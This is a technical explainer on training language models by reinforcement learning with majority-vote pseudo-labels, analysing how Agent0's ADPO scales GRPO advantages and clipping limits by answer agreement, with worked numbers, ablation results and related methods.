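# Ambiguity-aware policy optimisation: scaling a language model's training signal by its agreement with itself

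## Training a model on its own majority answers

Ambiguity-aware policy optimisation trains a language model by reinforcement learning on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, a program treats the most frequent answer as correct, and training makes that answer more probable. When the answers barely agree, the most frequent one is often wrong, so an ambiguity-aware method multiplies the training signal from that question by a small weight. In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, Ambiguity-Dynamic Policy Optimization (ADPO), for a system where one copy of a model writes tasks and another learns to solve them.

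### Policy, reward and update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over actions is called a policy. The model is therefore a policy, usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt (the training question), $y$ is the response and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sampling a response means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses.

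A reward is a number attached to a response. In nearly all the work discussed here it is 1 if the final answer matches some target and 0 if it does not. Training looks for parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible, and the standard tool is the policy gradient, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

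The first factor, $\hat{A}$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than some baseline. The second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. The update raises the response's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, so multiplying a prompt's advantages by a small number is enough to reduce that prompt's influence.

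### Two meanings of "unverifiable"

Researchers use "unverifiable" for two different situations. In the first, a short answer exists and a program could compare responses with it, but nobody has supplied it. A typical example is a competition problem whose integer answer is missing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject this way, as verifiable tasks for which correct answers are hard to obtain.

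In the other situation, no program could do the matching even if a good answer were available. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "unverifiable" only for data that no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check. Their main example is the long mathematical proof. Essays also qualify, but proofs in a formal language do not, since a proof checker can accept or reject them mechanically. Their setting is nearly the reverse of the missing-integer case, because the reference proof is available but there is no easy way to compare anything with it.

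Majority voting only makes sense in the case of the missing integer. To count votes, a program needs a rule for deciding whether two responses give the same answer, and He and colleagues observe that many general tasks have no such rule. Ten essays, for example, would be ten different answers with one vote each. Tasks with several valid answers have a milder version of this problem.

Most experiments on agreement weights use mathematics or multiple-choice questions that have gold labels, meaning known correct answers. The experimenters withhold these labels during training and use them in evaluation to count how often the majority vote was wrong. The evidence therefore comes from tasks that already had an answer key, and it applies to essays and informal proofs only by analogy.

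### The GRPO advantage, with numbers

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually takes its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

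$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In words, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives ten responses to a prompt and six of them end in the same answer. With no gold label available, that answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The six responses get reward 1 and the other four get 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), about 0.49. Each majority response thus has an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each of the rest has −0.6 / 0.49, or about −1.22. (Software that divides by nine instead of ten in the standard deviation gets +0.77 and −1.16.)

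The majority share, $p$, is the fraction of responses that give the most frequent answer, here 0.6. For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula reduces to $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for majority responses and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the rest. If only two responses in ten agree, each of those two gets +2.0 and the others get −0.5. If nine agree, each gets +0.33 and the remaining one gets −3.0. The absolute values of the ten advantages add up to 8.0 when two responses agree, 9.8 when six do, 6.0 when nine do and 0 when all ten do. The strength of plain GRPO's training signal therefore depends on agreement. A unanimous prompt gives no signal, and the total signal is largest when half the responses share the majority answer. The fewer responses share that answer, the larger the advantage each of them gets.

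The advantages then enter a clipped objective, which GRPO takes over from PPO:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With a clipping limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a response with a positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled, or one with a negative advantage falls to 0.8 times its original probability. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula token by token and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

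Clipping is used because taking several steps on the same samples can change a policy far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint, and 0.82 with a clipping limit of 0.2. The limit restricts how much one batch can change a response's probability, but it applies equally to right and wrong labels.

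### Test-time reinforcement learning

Most current work builds on *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025), which ran GRPO on a benchmark's questions without their answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, and a program extracted the final answers and took the most common one as the pseudo-label. The update used 32 of the 64 responses, with reward 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The model sampled again after each update, so the pseudo-labels changed along with the policy. *TTRL* used the gold labels only to evaluate the model.

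The table shows the percentage of single responses from two of the models that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
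| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

These gains are large for a procedure that uses no gold labels, and on MATH-500 the learning curve was close to that of a model trained on the same questions with gold labels. On every benchmark where the two were compared, a single response after training was correct more often than a majority vote among 64 responses before training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the vote before training was 66.4% accurate on MATH-500.

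Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its response and state an answer within the token limit, rather than from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, under a cap of 3,072. Before training, that model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of middling difficulty. On the hardest level, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model starts with too little knowledge of the task.

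Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works when many of the labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial pseudo-labels of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those a gold label would have given. The wrong answers were scattered, with the most frequent one making up just 16.6% of all predictions. If the correct answer is 7 and the vote picks 12, a response ending in 30 still gets a reward of 0, as it would with the correct label. They call this a "lucky hit".

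The 92% overstates how reliable the training signal is, because it counts every reward equally and GRPO does not. At a majority share of 16.6%, the formula above gives each majority response an advantage of about +2.24 and every other response about −0.45. When the label is wrong, every response that receives +2.24 is wrong, so these few responses strongly reinforce a single wrong answer. The many responses correctly given zero reward only slightly discourage the other wrong answers.

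### Why the loop favours the answer already in front

Nothing in the voting rule refers to the truth. He and colleagues work out what this implies for one prompt in isolation. They hold the reward fixed and solve for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for leaving the previous policy. In that solution the probability of every response with the majority answer grows by a factor $e^{1/\beta}$ before everything is rescaled to sum to one. The model's total probability on the majority answer, which the majority share estimates, therefore goes from $p$ to

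$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.30 rises to 0.54, then 0.76, then 0.90. A real update makes a smaller change in the same direction, so the next vote is among responses that already favour the winner more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the bad case, where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

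He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. They report experiments that support both assumptions. The first is easy to accept when a prompt has a clear favourite. But if the top answer has three votes in ten and the runner-up has two, a fresh sample could easily reverse their order, and these are the prompts at issue here.

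In a separate experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. In 22 of them, training only made the model more likely to give the answer it began with, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the answer was correct. The reward was the model's confidence in its response, not a vote, so the result supports the general pattern more than the formula.

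The TTRL models beat their own initial vote, which would be impossible if a label affected only its own prompt. All prompts share one set of parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. He and colleagues trained on six problems, again one at a time, where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. The account of a single prompt doesn't explain what thousands of labels do together. Longer training can still reduce accuracy. In their runs with majority rewards, accuracy first rose and later fell while agreement kept climbing, a pattern known as collapse.

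### The case for down-weighting, as four premises

Xia and colleagues argue that plain GRPO treats all prompts alike, that the majority answer is prone to error when agreement is low, and that training on such answers at full strength risks reinforcing bad reasoning. They therefore multiply the advantages by a factor that increases with the majority share. Their argument depends on four assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others hold.

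1. Low agreement marks bad labels. It plausibly does on average. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model can also be decisively wrong, and then agreement is high, the label is bad, and drawing more samples only makes the vote firmer.

2. Bad labels do harm. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when consensus is weak. Wilson and colleagues hold that the errors of different prompts mostly cancel within a batch, in which case a wrong label costs much less than its effect on its own prompt suggests.

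3. A smaller update limits the harm. A positive weight changes the size of a push and never its sign, so a wrong majority answer still gains probability, only more slowly. In He and colleagues' formula, halving the reward doubles the number of rounds and leaves the end point where it was. The delay helps only if something else, such as learning from other prompts, corrects the vote in the meantime.

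4. The signal given up is worth less than the harm avoided. Prompts that split the vote are often the ones at the edge of what the model can do, and some of their majority answers are right. A weight that depends on agreement alone shrinks the updates from those correct labels by the same factor as the updates from wrong labels at the same majority share.

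## Scaling the advantage by agreement: the method in Agent0

Agent0 uses no training questions from outside. One copy of the model, the curriculum agent, writes the questions, and another, the executor, learns to answer them and can run Python code while it works. Xia and colleagues built the system twice, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, open models with about four and eight billion parameters. Each training cycle updates the curriculum agent for at most five steps while the executor stays frozen, then updates the executor for at most 40 steps while the curriculum agent stays frozen. Xia and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

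### From a generated question to a stored label

The curriculum agent's instructions ask for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. To see how hard a problem really is, the executor answers it ten times. The majority share $p$ of those ten answers then determines an uncertainty reward for the curriculum agent:

$$R_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

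A problem scores 1 if five of the ten responses agree, 0.6 if three or seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. Xia and colleagues treat $p = 0.5$ as the point of greatest uncertainty, which is strictly true only when there are two possible answers.

The full reward also includes a bonus for each call to the Python interpreter, up to four calls. A problem with $p = 0.7$ that leads to several tool calls can therefore receive a higher reward than one with $p = 0.5$ that leads to none. A penalty applies to problems that resemble others in the same batch, and a problem in the wrong format receives zero reward. Xia and colleagues took the repetition penalty, and probably the uncertainty reward, from R-Zero, an earlier two-agent system without tools that Huang and colleagues published in 2025.

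Once trained, the curriculum agent writes a large pool of problems, and the executor answers each one ten times. A filter keeps the problems with $p$ from 0.3 to 0.8. Xia and colleagues also give the rule as $|p - 0.5| \le 0.25$, which lowers the upper limit to 0.75. Because ten responses move $p$ in steps of 0.1, the two rules differ only for problems with eight matching answers. For each problem kept, the program stores the question, the majority answer and $p$. The executor's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, although the curriculum agent also has to supply an answer.

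The filter limits what Agent0 can show about weak agreement. It keeps problems on which only two responses in ten agree out of the executor's training, so the agreement weight acts only on problems where at least three do. If the answer is numerical, three matching responses are already well above chance, because random guesses would almost never coincide. The upper cutoff is imprecise because ten responses are a small sample. An executor that gives the same answer 90% of the time will still produce eight or fewer matching responses in about 26% of samples, and the problem will pass as moderately hard.

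### The agreement weight

The executor now trains on the stored prompts. For each one it writes 16 new responses, and a response gets reward 1 if its final answer matches the stored pseudo-label. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual. ADPO then multiplies every advantage of the prompt by the same number:

$$\tilde{A}_i = s\,\hat{A}_i, \qquad s = f(p),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function of the stored majority share.

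Suppose five of the first ten responses gave the answer 12, and six of the 16 new ones gave it too. Plain GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other ten −0.77. If $f(p)$ equalled $p$, the weight would be 0.5 and the advantages would become +0.65 and −0.39.

The multiplication has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor in the rewards. Suppose four responses in ten match the label, and each of them gets a reward of 0.4 instead of 1 to discount the prompt. The mean reward falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.196. A matching response then has an advantage of 0.24 / 0.196, or +1.22, the same as with a reward of 1. ADPO avoids this by scaling the advantages instead of the rewards.

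Xia and colleagues say only that $f$ increases, and their algorithm listing gives no formula for it. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Agent0 Series* (2025), the code came out on 29 November 2025, nine days after the paper. In *code release Agent0*, the developer richard-peng-xia names core_algos.py as the file that implements ADPO, and sets the filter at 0.3 and 0.8, but the accompanying instructions give no formula for $f$ either. These sources therefore do not establish which form of $f$ Agent0's experiments used. The gap is serious because an $f$ that rose from 0.9 to 1 across the band would hardly alter GRPO, while one that rose from 0.1 to 1 would nearly remove the prompts at the lower end.

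### The weighting that GRPO already contains

ADPO's stated motive is that standard GRPO treats all training samples equally. It does not, quite. With the advantages worked out in the previous section, the mean absolute advantage of a group in which a share $p$ of the responses has reward 1 is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This quantity reaches its maximum of 1 at $p = 0.5$. It measures the total push on the responses, without subtracting pushes that cancel. But the net effect has the same shape in the simplest model of a policy, where a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability of the rewarded answer through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected change in $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

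GRPO thus already weights prompts by agreement, most heavily when votes are evenly split, and ADPO multiplies this weight by a second one, $f(p)$. If $f(p) = p$, for example, the mean absolute advantage becomes $2p\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its derivative is zero when $3(1-p) = p$, so the peak moves from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.75$. The table also includes the curriculum agent's uncertainty reward for comparison.

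| Majority share $p$ | Curriculum agent's uncertainty reward | Mean absolute advantage, GRPO | Mean absolute advantage with $s = p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Under plain GRPO, a prompt with three matching responses in ten has about 15% more signal than one with eight. With $s = p$, the first has less than half as much as the second. A steeper function would move the peak further. For $f(p) = p^a$, the peak is at $(2a+1)/(2a+2)$, which gives 0.67 for a square root and 0.83 for a square. The relative sizes of the prompts' signals matter more than their absolute sizes, because Adam-family optimisers, which are common in this kind of training, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. Halving every prompt's signal would therefore change little.

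*What If Consensus Lies?* objects to GRPO because the positive advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ grows as consensus weakens. With $s = p$, that advantage becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it falls from 1.53 to 0.46 at $p = 0.3$ and from 0.50 to 0.40 at $p = 0.8$. Each response with the majority answer therefore still gets a slightly stronger upward push on the doubtful prompt than on the confident one. The doubtful prompt's total is smaller mainly because each of its many dissenting responses gets an advantage of only −0.20, compared with −1.60 for each of the few dissenting responses on the confident prompt.

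So $s = p$ gives rather weak protection against reinforcing wrong reasoning, which Xia and colleagues want to prevent. With $s = p^2$, the two upward pushes would be 0.14 and 0.32, much closer to what the argument requires. Which of these Agent0 resembles depends on $f$, which is unknown.

### When the stored share goes out of date

These formulas assume that the weight and the advantages are based on the same share, but Agent0 computes them from different samples. The stored $p$ comes from ten responses by the executor before the training stage, while the advantages come from 16 responses by the current executor. If $q$ is the share of those 16 that match the stored label, the mean absolute advantage is $f(p) \cdot 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

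The two can differ by chance even before training. If the executor gives its most common answer to a prompt half the time and spreads the rest over many others, ten responses will contain between three and seven copies of that answer in about 89% of samples. Two such prompts could therefore enter the dataset with stored shares of 0.3 and 0.7, and with $s = p$ the second would count more than twice as much as the first for the whole stage.

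Training then widens the gap between the stored share and the current one. Suppose a prompt has a stored share of 0.5 and, some steps later, 14 of the 16 new responses match its label. With $s = p$, the stored share gives a mean absolute advantage of 0.33, whereas a weight computed from the current group would give 0.58. The label can also go stale. An answer that won the original vote by four to three may get only five votes in the new group while the former runner-up gets seven, and the program will keep rewarding the old winner.

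Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, chose the other design for AnchorLoop, a system that extends Agent0 and keeps ADPO. At every step, they resample the executor's responses and take a new majority answer. They compute the weight and the clipping limit from that same group, so $p$ and $q$ are always equal.

### The variable clipping limit

The other half of ADPO concerns the upper clipping limit. Xia and colleagues found that most tokens that hit this limit had low probabilities, because the limit applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can reach 1 without hitting the limit. They infer that a fixed limit holds back unusual lines of reasoning, and that this hurts most on ambiguous prompts, where they expect the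 correct reasoning to be improbable under the current policy.

ADPO therefore makes the upper limit a decreasing function of $p$ and keeps the lower limit fixed. Xia and colleagues give no formula for this function either. In verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)*, a documentation page for the training library Agent0 is built on, one example command sets the upper limit to 0.2 and another sets it to 0.28. If the limits were 0.2 for confident prompts and 0.28 for ambiguous ones, the token at 0.01 could rise to 0.0120 and 0.0128 respectively within one batch.

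So on a low-agreement prompt, ADPO scales down the advantage but lets the policy move further before clipping. How much these two changes offset each other depends on how many gradient steps the program takes on each batch. Multiplying an advantage by a positive number changes how quickly an update reaches the clipping ratio, but not the ratio itself. With a weight of 0.3, a response's probability needs roughly three times as many small steps to reach the same limit. If the program takes only a few steps, the probability doesn't reach the limit on a low-agreement prompt, so widening the limit has no effect. If it takes many, the limit determines how far the probability moves, and it can move further on a low-agreement prompt than on a high-agreement one despite the smaller weight.

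The reasons for the two parts conflict more deeply. The upper limit restrains only responses with a positive advantage, and in Agent0 those are the ones that match the stored label. If the majority answer is wrong and a rare response contains the right one, that response has a negative advantage, so training makes it less probable and a wider upper limit does not help it. The wider limit instead allows larger increases in the probability of improbable tokens in responses that reached the wrong majority answer.

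The wider limit is thus useful when a correct answer won a narrow vote and some of the responses behind it took an unusual route worth encouraging, while the agreement weight is useful when the label is wrong. Both apply to the same low-agreement prompts, and $p$ doesn't distinguish the two cases. A designer could still want both as a hedge. But Xia and colleagues' argument that correct reasoning is often in the tail of the distribution supports the wider limit only if the vote has already picked the correct answer.

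### What the ablation tests

Xia and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system and measure how much performance drops, on the 8B model. The table gives average scores, in percent, separately for seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. The last row shows the starting model with access to Python but no further training.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
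|---|---|---|
| Full Agent0 | 58.2 | 36.7 |
| GRPO in place of ADPO | 56.2 | 34.9 |
| No multi-turn reasoning | 55.9 | 35.3 |
| No tool reward for the curriculum agent | 48.7 | 31.8 |
| No repetition penalty | 47.9 | 31.3 |
| Untrained curriculum agent | 46.8 | 29.5 |
| Starting model with Python | 53.2 | 31.2 |

Replacing ADPO with GRPO lowered scores by 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.8 in general reasoning. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that GRPO ignores how reliable the pseudo-labels are, and conclude that ambiguity scaling works. The experiment can't support that conclusion by itself, because it restored both the standard advantages and the standard clipping. The whole benefit could have come from the wider clipping limit, and the agreement weight could have had no effect or even done some harm. Separating the two effects would take one run with only the agreement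 weight and another with only the variable clipping limit.

The full system gained 1.4 points in mathematics between its first and second cycles and 1.7 between its second and third. ADPO improved the score by slightly more than one extra cycle did, since the version without it finished just below the full system's score after two cycles. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the score would vary between runs of the same version.

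We also can't tell much from these figures about whether ADPO prevents collapse, as it might be expected to. The main results highlight each model's peak score during training. If the ablation does the same, a version that peaked at 56.2 and then declined would have the same reported score as one that stayed at 56.2.

The rows for the curriculum agent may be more informative. With an untrained curriculum agent, or one trained without the tool reward or the repetition penalty, the executor ended with a lower mathematics score than the starting model had with Python. ADPO was presumably active in all three runs, since the ablation removes one component at a time. Training on poor or repetitive questions made the model worse, and discounting low-agreement prompts did not prevent it. Some of the damage may have come from prompts with high agreement, which ADPO favours. The cause may instead be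 narrow training material, which no weight based on $p$ could fix. In either case, the choice of questions affected the score far more (about ten points) than the choice between ADPO and GRPO (about two).

### Later versions and relatives

AnchorLoop is the most direct successor to Agent0. Liao and colleagues report average gains over Agent0 of 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.8 in general reasoning, on thirteen benchmarks. Both systems use ADPO, so these gains are not evidence for or against it. Liao and colleagues also relax the conditions on ADPO's functions, requiring only that the weight never decrease as $p$ rises and that the upper limit never increase, so even a constant weight would be allowed.

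They add an anchor, a frozen copy of the executor from the previous cycle, which also answers each prompt. Each response from the current executor receives one advantage for matching the current majority answer and another based on the difference between matching that answer and matching the anchor's majority answer. The final advantage mixes the two in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and ADPO's weight multiplies the mixture.

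AnchorLoop gives relatively more weight to prompts whose majority answer differs between the two copies. When the two majorities agree, the second advantage is zero for every response, so the prompt keeps only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its usual signal. When they disagree and the anchor's answer doesn't occur in the current group, the two advantages are identical and the prompt keeps its full signal. Many of the prompts with differing majorities are likely to be close votes, where a few responses can change the winner, and ADPO gives close votes less weight because their $p$ is low. The reported gains are compatible with Agent0 having discounted such prompts too much, though the anchor changes other things as well.

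Other methods use a cutoff instead of scaling the training signal. *What If Consensus Lies?* gives the leading answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the responses and is more than 12.5 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. A vote of four to three among ten responses therefore produces no positive label, whereas ADPO with $s = p$ would train on the winner at a weight of 0.4. For Qwen2.5-3B, with 32 responses per question for the vote, the method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks to 34.7%, from 33.1% with plain majority training. Most of the gain came from the AIME 2025 competition, where accuracy rose from 2.6% to 8.4%. Accuracy on Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, fell from 31.6% to 29.5%. The method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding labels.

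*PaceReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to answer briefly, comes closer to a graded weight. Its confidence weight for the label falls to zero when the two leading answers tie. A weight based on $p$ alone can't do this. If an answer gets five of ten votes, $p = 0.5$ whether the other five all go to one answer or are scattered among several, though the scattered vote is much stronger evidence for the winner. Yang and colleagues list other fixes, including SCOPE, which combines agreement among subgroups of responses with the model's confidence in individual reasoning steps. RESTRAIN softens the vote by giving partial credit to several answers.

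*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also uses the abbreviation ADPO, but for a method unrelated to Agent0's. Its method trains one model both to answer questions about images and to check its answers.

### Seeking split votes, then discounting them

Agent0 rewards the curriculum agent most for prompts at $p = 0.5$, but gives those prompts less weight than prompts with higher agreement when it trains the executor. With $s = p$, the prompts at $p = 0.8$ give the executor its largest signal in the table and the curriculum agent its smallest reward. The curriculum agent gets the same reward, 0.6, for prompts at $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$. GRPO also gives the two equal signal, since $p(1-p)$ is the same for both, but the weight makes the signal from the second 2.3 times as large as the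 signal from the first.

This need not be a mistake, because the uncertainty reward is a guess about where the executor has something to learn, and the weight is a guess about whether the label is right. The executor can have something to learn from a prompt whose label is unreliable. But Agent0 has only one measurement, $p$, for both purposes. Difficulty and doubt about the label both appear as a low $p$, so Agent0 can't pick out prompts that are hard and well labelled.

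The uncertainty reward also rewards disagreement from any source, including a defective question. Xia and colleagues print nine representative questions from the curriculum agent. One asks for a proof of an inequality, which leaves no final answer to vote on. Another divides a circle into 2,023 equal arcs, then discusses two diametrically opposite points of the same colour. Since 2,023 is odd, no two of the dividing points are opposite each other. An executor given such a question may well produce several answers, which would earn the curriculum agent a high reward. The agreement weight is a sensible safeguard against these prompts, which the system's own incentives encourage, but it is only a partial one because seven responses in ten may share the same misreading.

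The curriculum moved toward harder questions. Xia and colleagues tested the first cycle's executor on the questions from all three cycles, and its pass rate fell from 64.0% to 58.5% and then 51.0%. They do not explain which answers counted as correct. If a pass meant agreement with the majority answer, the average share would have been approaching one half, the curriculum agent's target. With $s = p$, training would then have scaled down the advantage more for later questions than for earlier ones.

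AnchorLoop probably adds to the pull toward split votes, although its new reward term has a different purpose. The term rewards the curriculum agent when the current executor agrees with itself more than the anchor does. But as Liao and colleagues point out, the two have identical parameters at that stage, so any difference comes from random sampling. For an answer with probability $p$, the typical gap between two samples of equal size is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which again peaks at one half, when the vote is evenly split.

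A simpler design would raise the curriculum agent's target to about 0.7 and drop the weight. This would use less computation on prompts whose training signal is then scaled down, but it might lose the prompts with middling agreement, from which the executor may learn the most. The filter already favours higher agreement slightly, because it extends further above 0.5 than below it. Whether a larger shift would help depends on how often the majority answer is right at agreement levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which Xia and colleagues do not report.

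## What agreement measures and how well it predicts a correct answer

The majority share only measures how concentrated a sample of answers is. The first premise behind an agreement weight is that a low share indicates a bad label. To judge a label by its share, we also need to know how concentrated the answers would be if the model were guessing, and how often a majority of that size is right. Both vary a great deal between tasks.

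### Chance agreement depends on the answer format

When a model answers a yes-or-no question ten times, one answer must get at least five votes, so $p$ can't fall below 0.5. If the model guesses at random, $p$ averages 0.62, because an exact five-five split happens only about a quarter of the time. Random guesses agree less often when there are more possible answers. The table gives the values for ten random responses.

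| Possible answers | Lowest possible $p$ | Average $p$ from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Open (any number, say) | 0.1 | about 0.10 |

The level of agreement that counts as "near chance" therefore varies between questions. With $s = p$, random guessing on a yes-or-no question gets about six times the weight of ten unrelated guesses on an open question. Agent0's filter, which keeps questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8, would keep a yes-or-no question about 98% of the time if the executor guessed at random.

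The majority share expected from guessing also falls as the sample grows. For a four-option question, it averages about 0.32 with fifty random responses and approaches 0.25 with more. A designer can correct for this by replacing $p$ with $(p-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the average share from guessing. The corrected value is 0 on average for a model that guesses and 1 for a model whose responses all agree. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) applies chance-corrected coefficients to the samples of a single model, apparently for the first time.

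Even the corrected value assumes that a guessing model picks each option equally often, and real models don't. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in 48 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the four-option science benchmark. The majority answer from gpt-4.1-mini had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of the questions. The model also chose option D about 16% of the time, whatever D contained. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions therefore comes from a shared preference for an option's position.

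### The same share can describe very different votes

A majority share of 0.5 can't distinguish a five-five tie, where the label depends on the program's tie-breaking rule, from a vote in which the leader's five rivals have one vote each. The vote margin separates the two cases. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vote counts of the two leading answers and $N$ is the number of responses, it is

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{N},$$

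which gives 0 for the tie and 0.4 for the scattered vote. *PaceReasoner* uses this quantity as its confidence weight.

How much the runner-up matters follows from a bound that Li and Long (2026) use in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability $a$ and the runner-up with probability $b$, the chance that the runner-up ties or wins a vote of $N$ responses is at most $e^{-NB}$, where

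$$B = -\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2\big).$$

When $a = 0.5$, $B$ is 0.166 for $b = 0.1$ and 0.0056 for $b = 0.4$. The second case needs about thirty times as many responses before we can be equally sure which answer is most likely, although that answer's share is the same in both cases.

Li and Long use "vote margin" to mean the correct answer's probability minus that of the most probable wrong answer. Their margin is negative whenever the model's most probable answer is wrong, but computing it requires the gold label. The observable margin is never negative, and it can be large even when the most probable answer is wrong.

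Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the whole vote. A program groups responses that mean the same thing and computes

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of responses in group $j$. The value is 0 for a unanimous vote and 2.30 for ten different answers. The tie scores 0.69 and the scattered vote 1.50, so entropy ranks the scattered vote as more uncertain, while the margin ranks it as less uncertain. There is no contradiction, because entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its answers and the margin measures how secure the winner is. For judging a label, the margin seems the more relevant of the two. A weight that falls with entropy would discount a clear winner with scattered rivals more heavily than a dead heat.

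### The error in ten samples

The majority share is also a noisy measurement. If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, the share of that answer in $N$ responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.16 for ten responses, 0.125 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. If five of ten responses match, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The winning answer's share of the votes is also biased upward, because the program picks the winner after counting the votes. For a model that splits evenly between two answers, the average share is 0.62 with ten responses and still 0.55 with 64.

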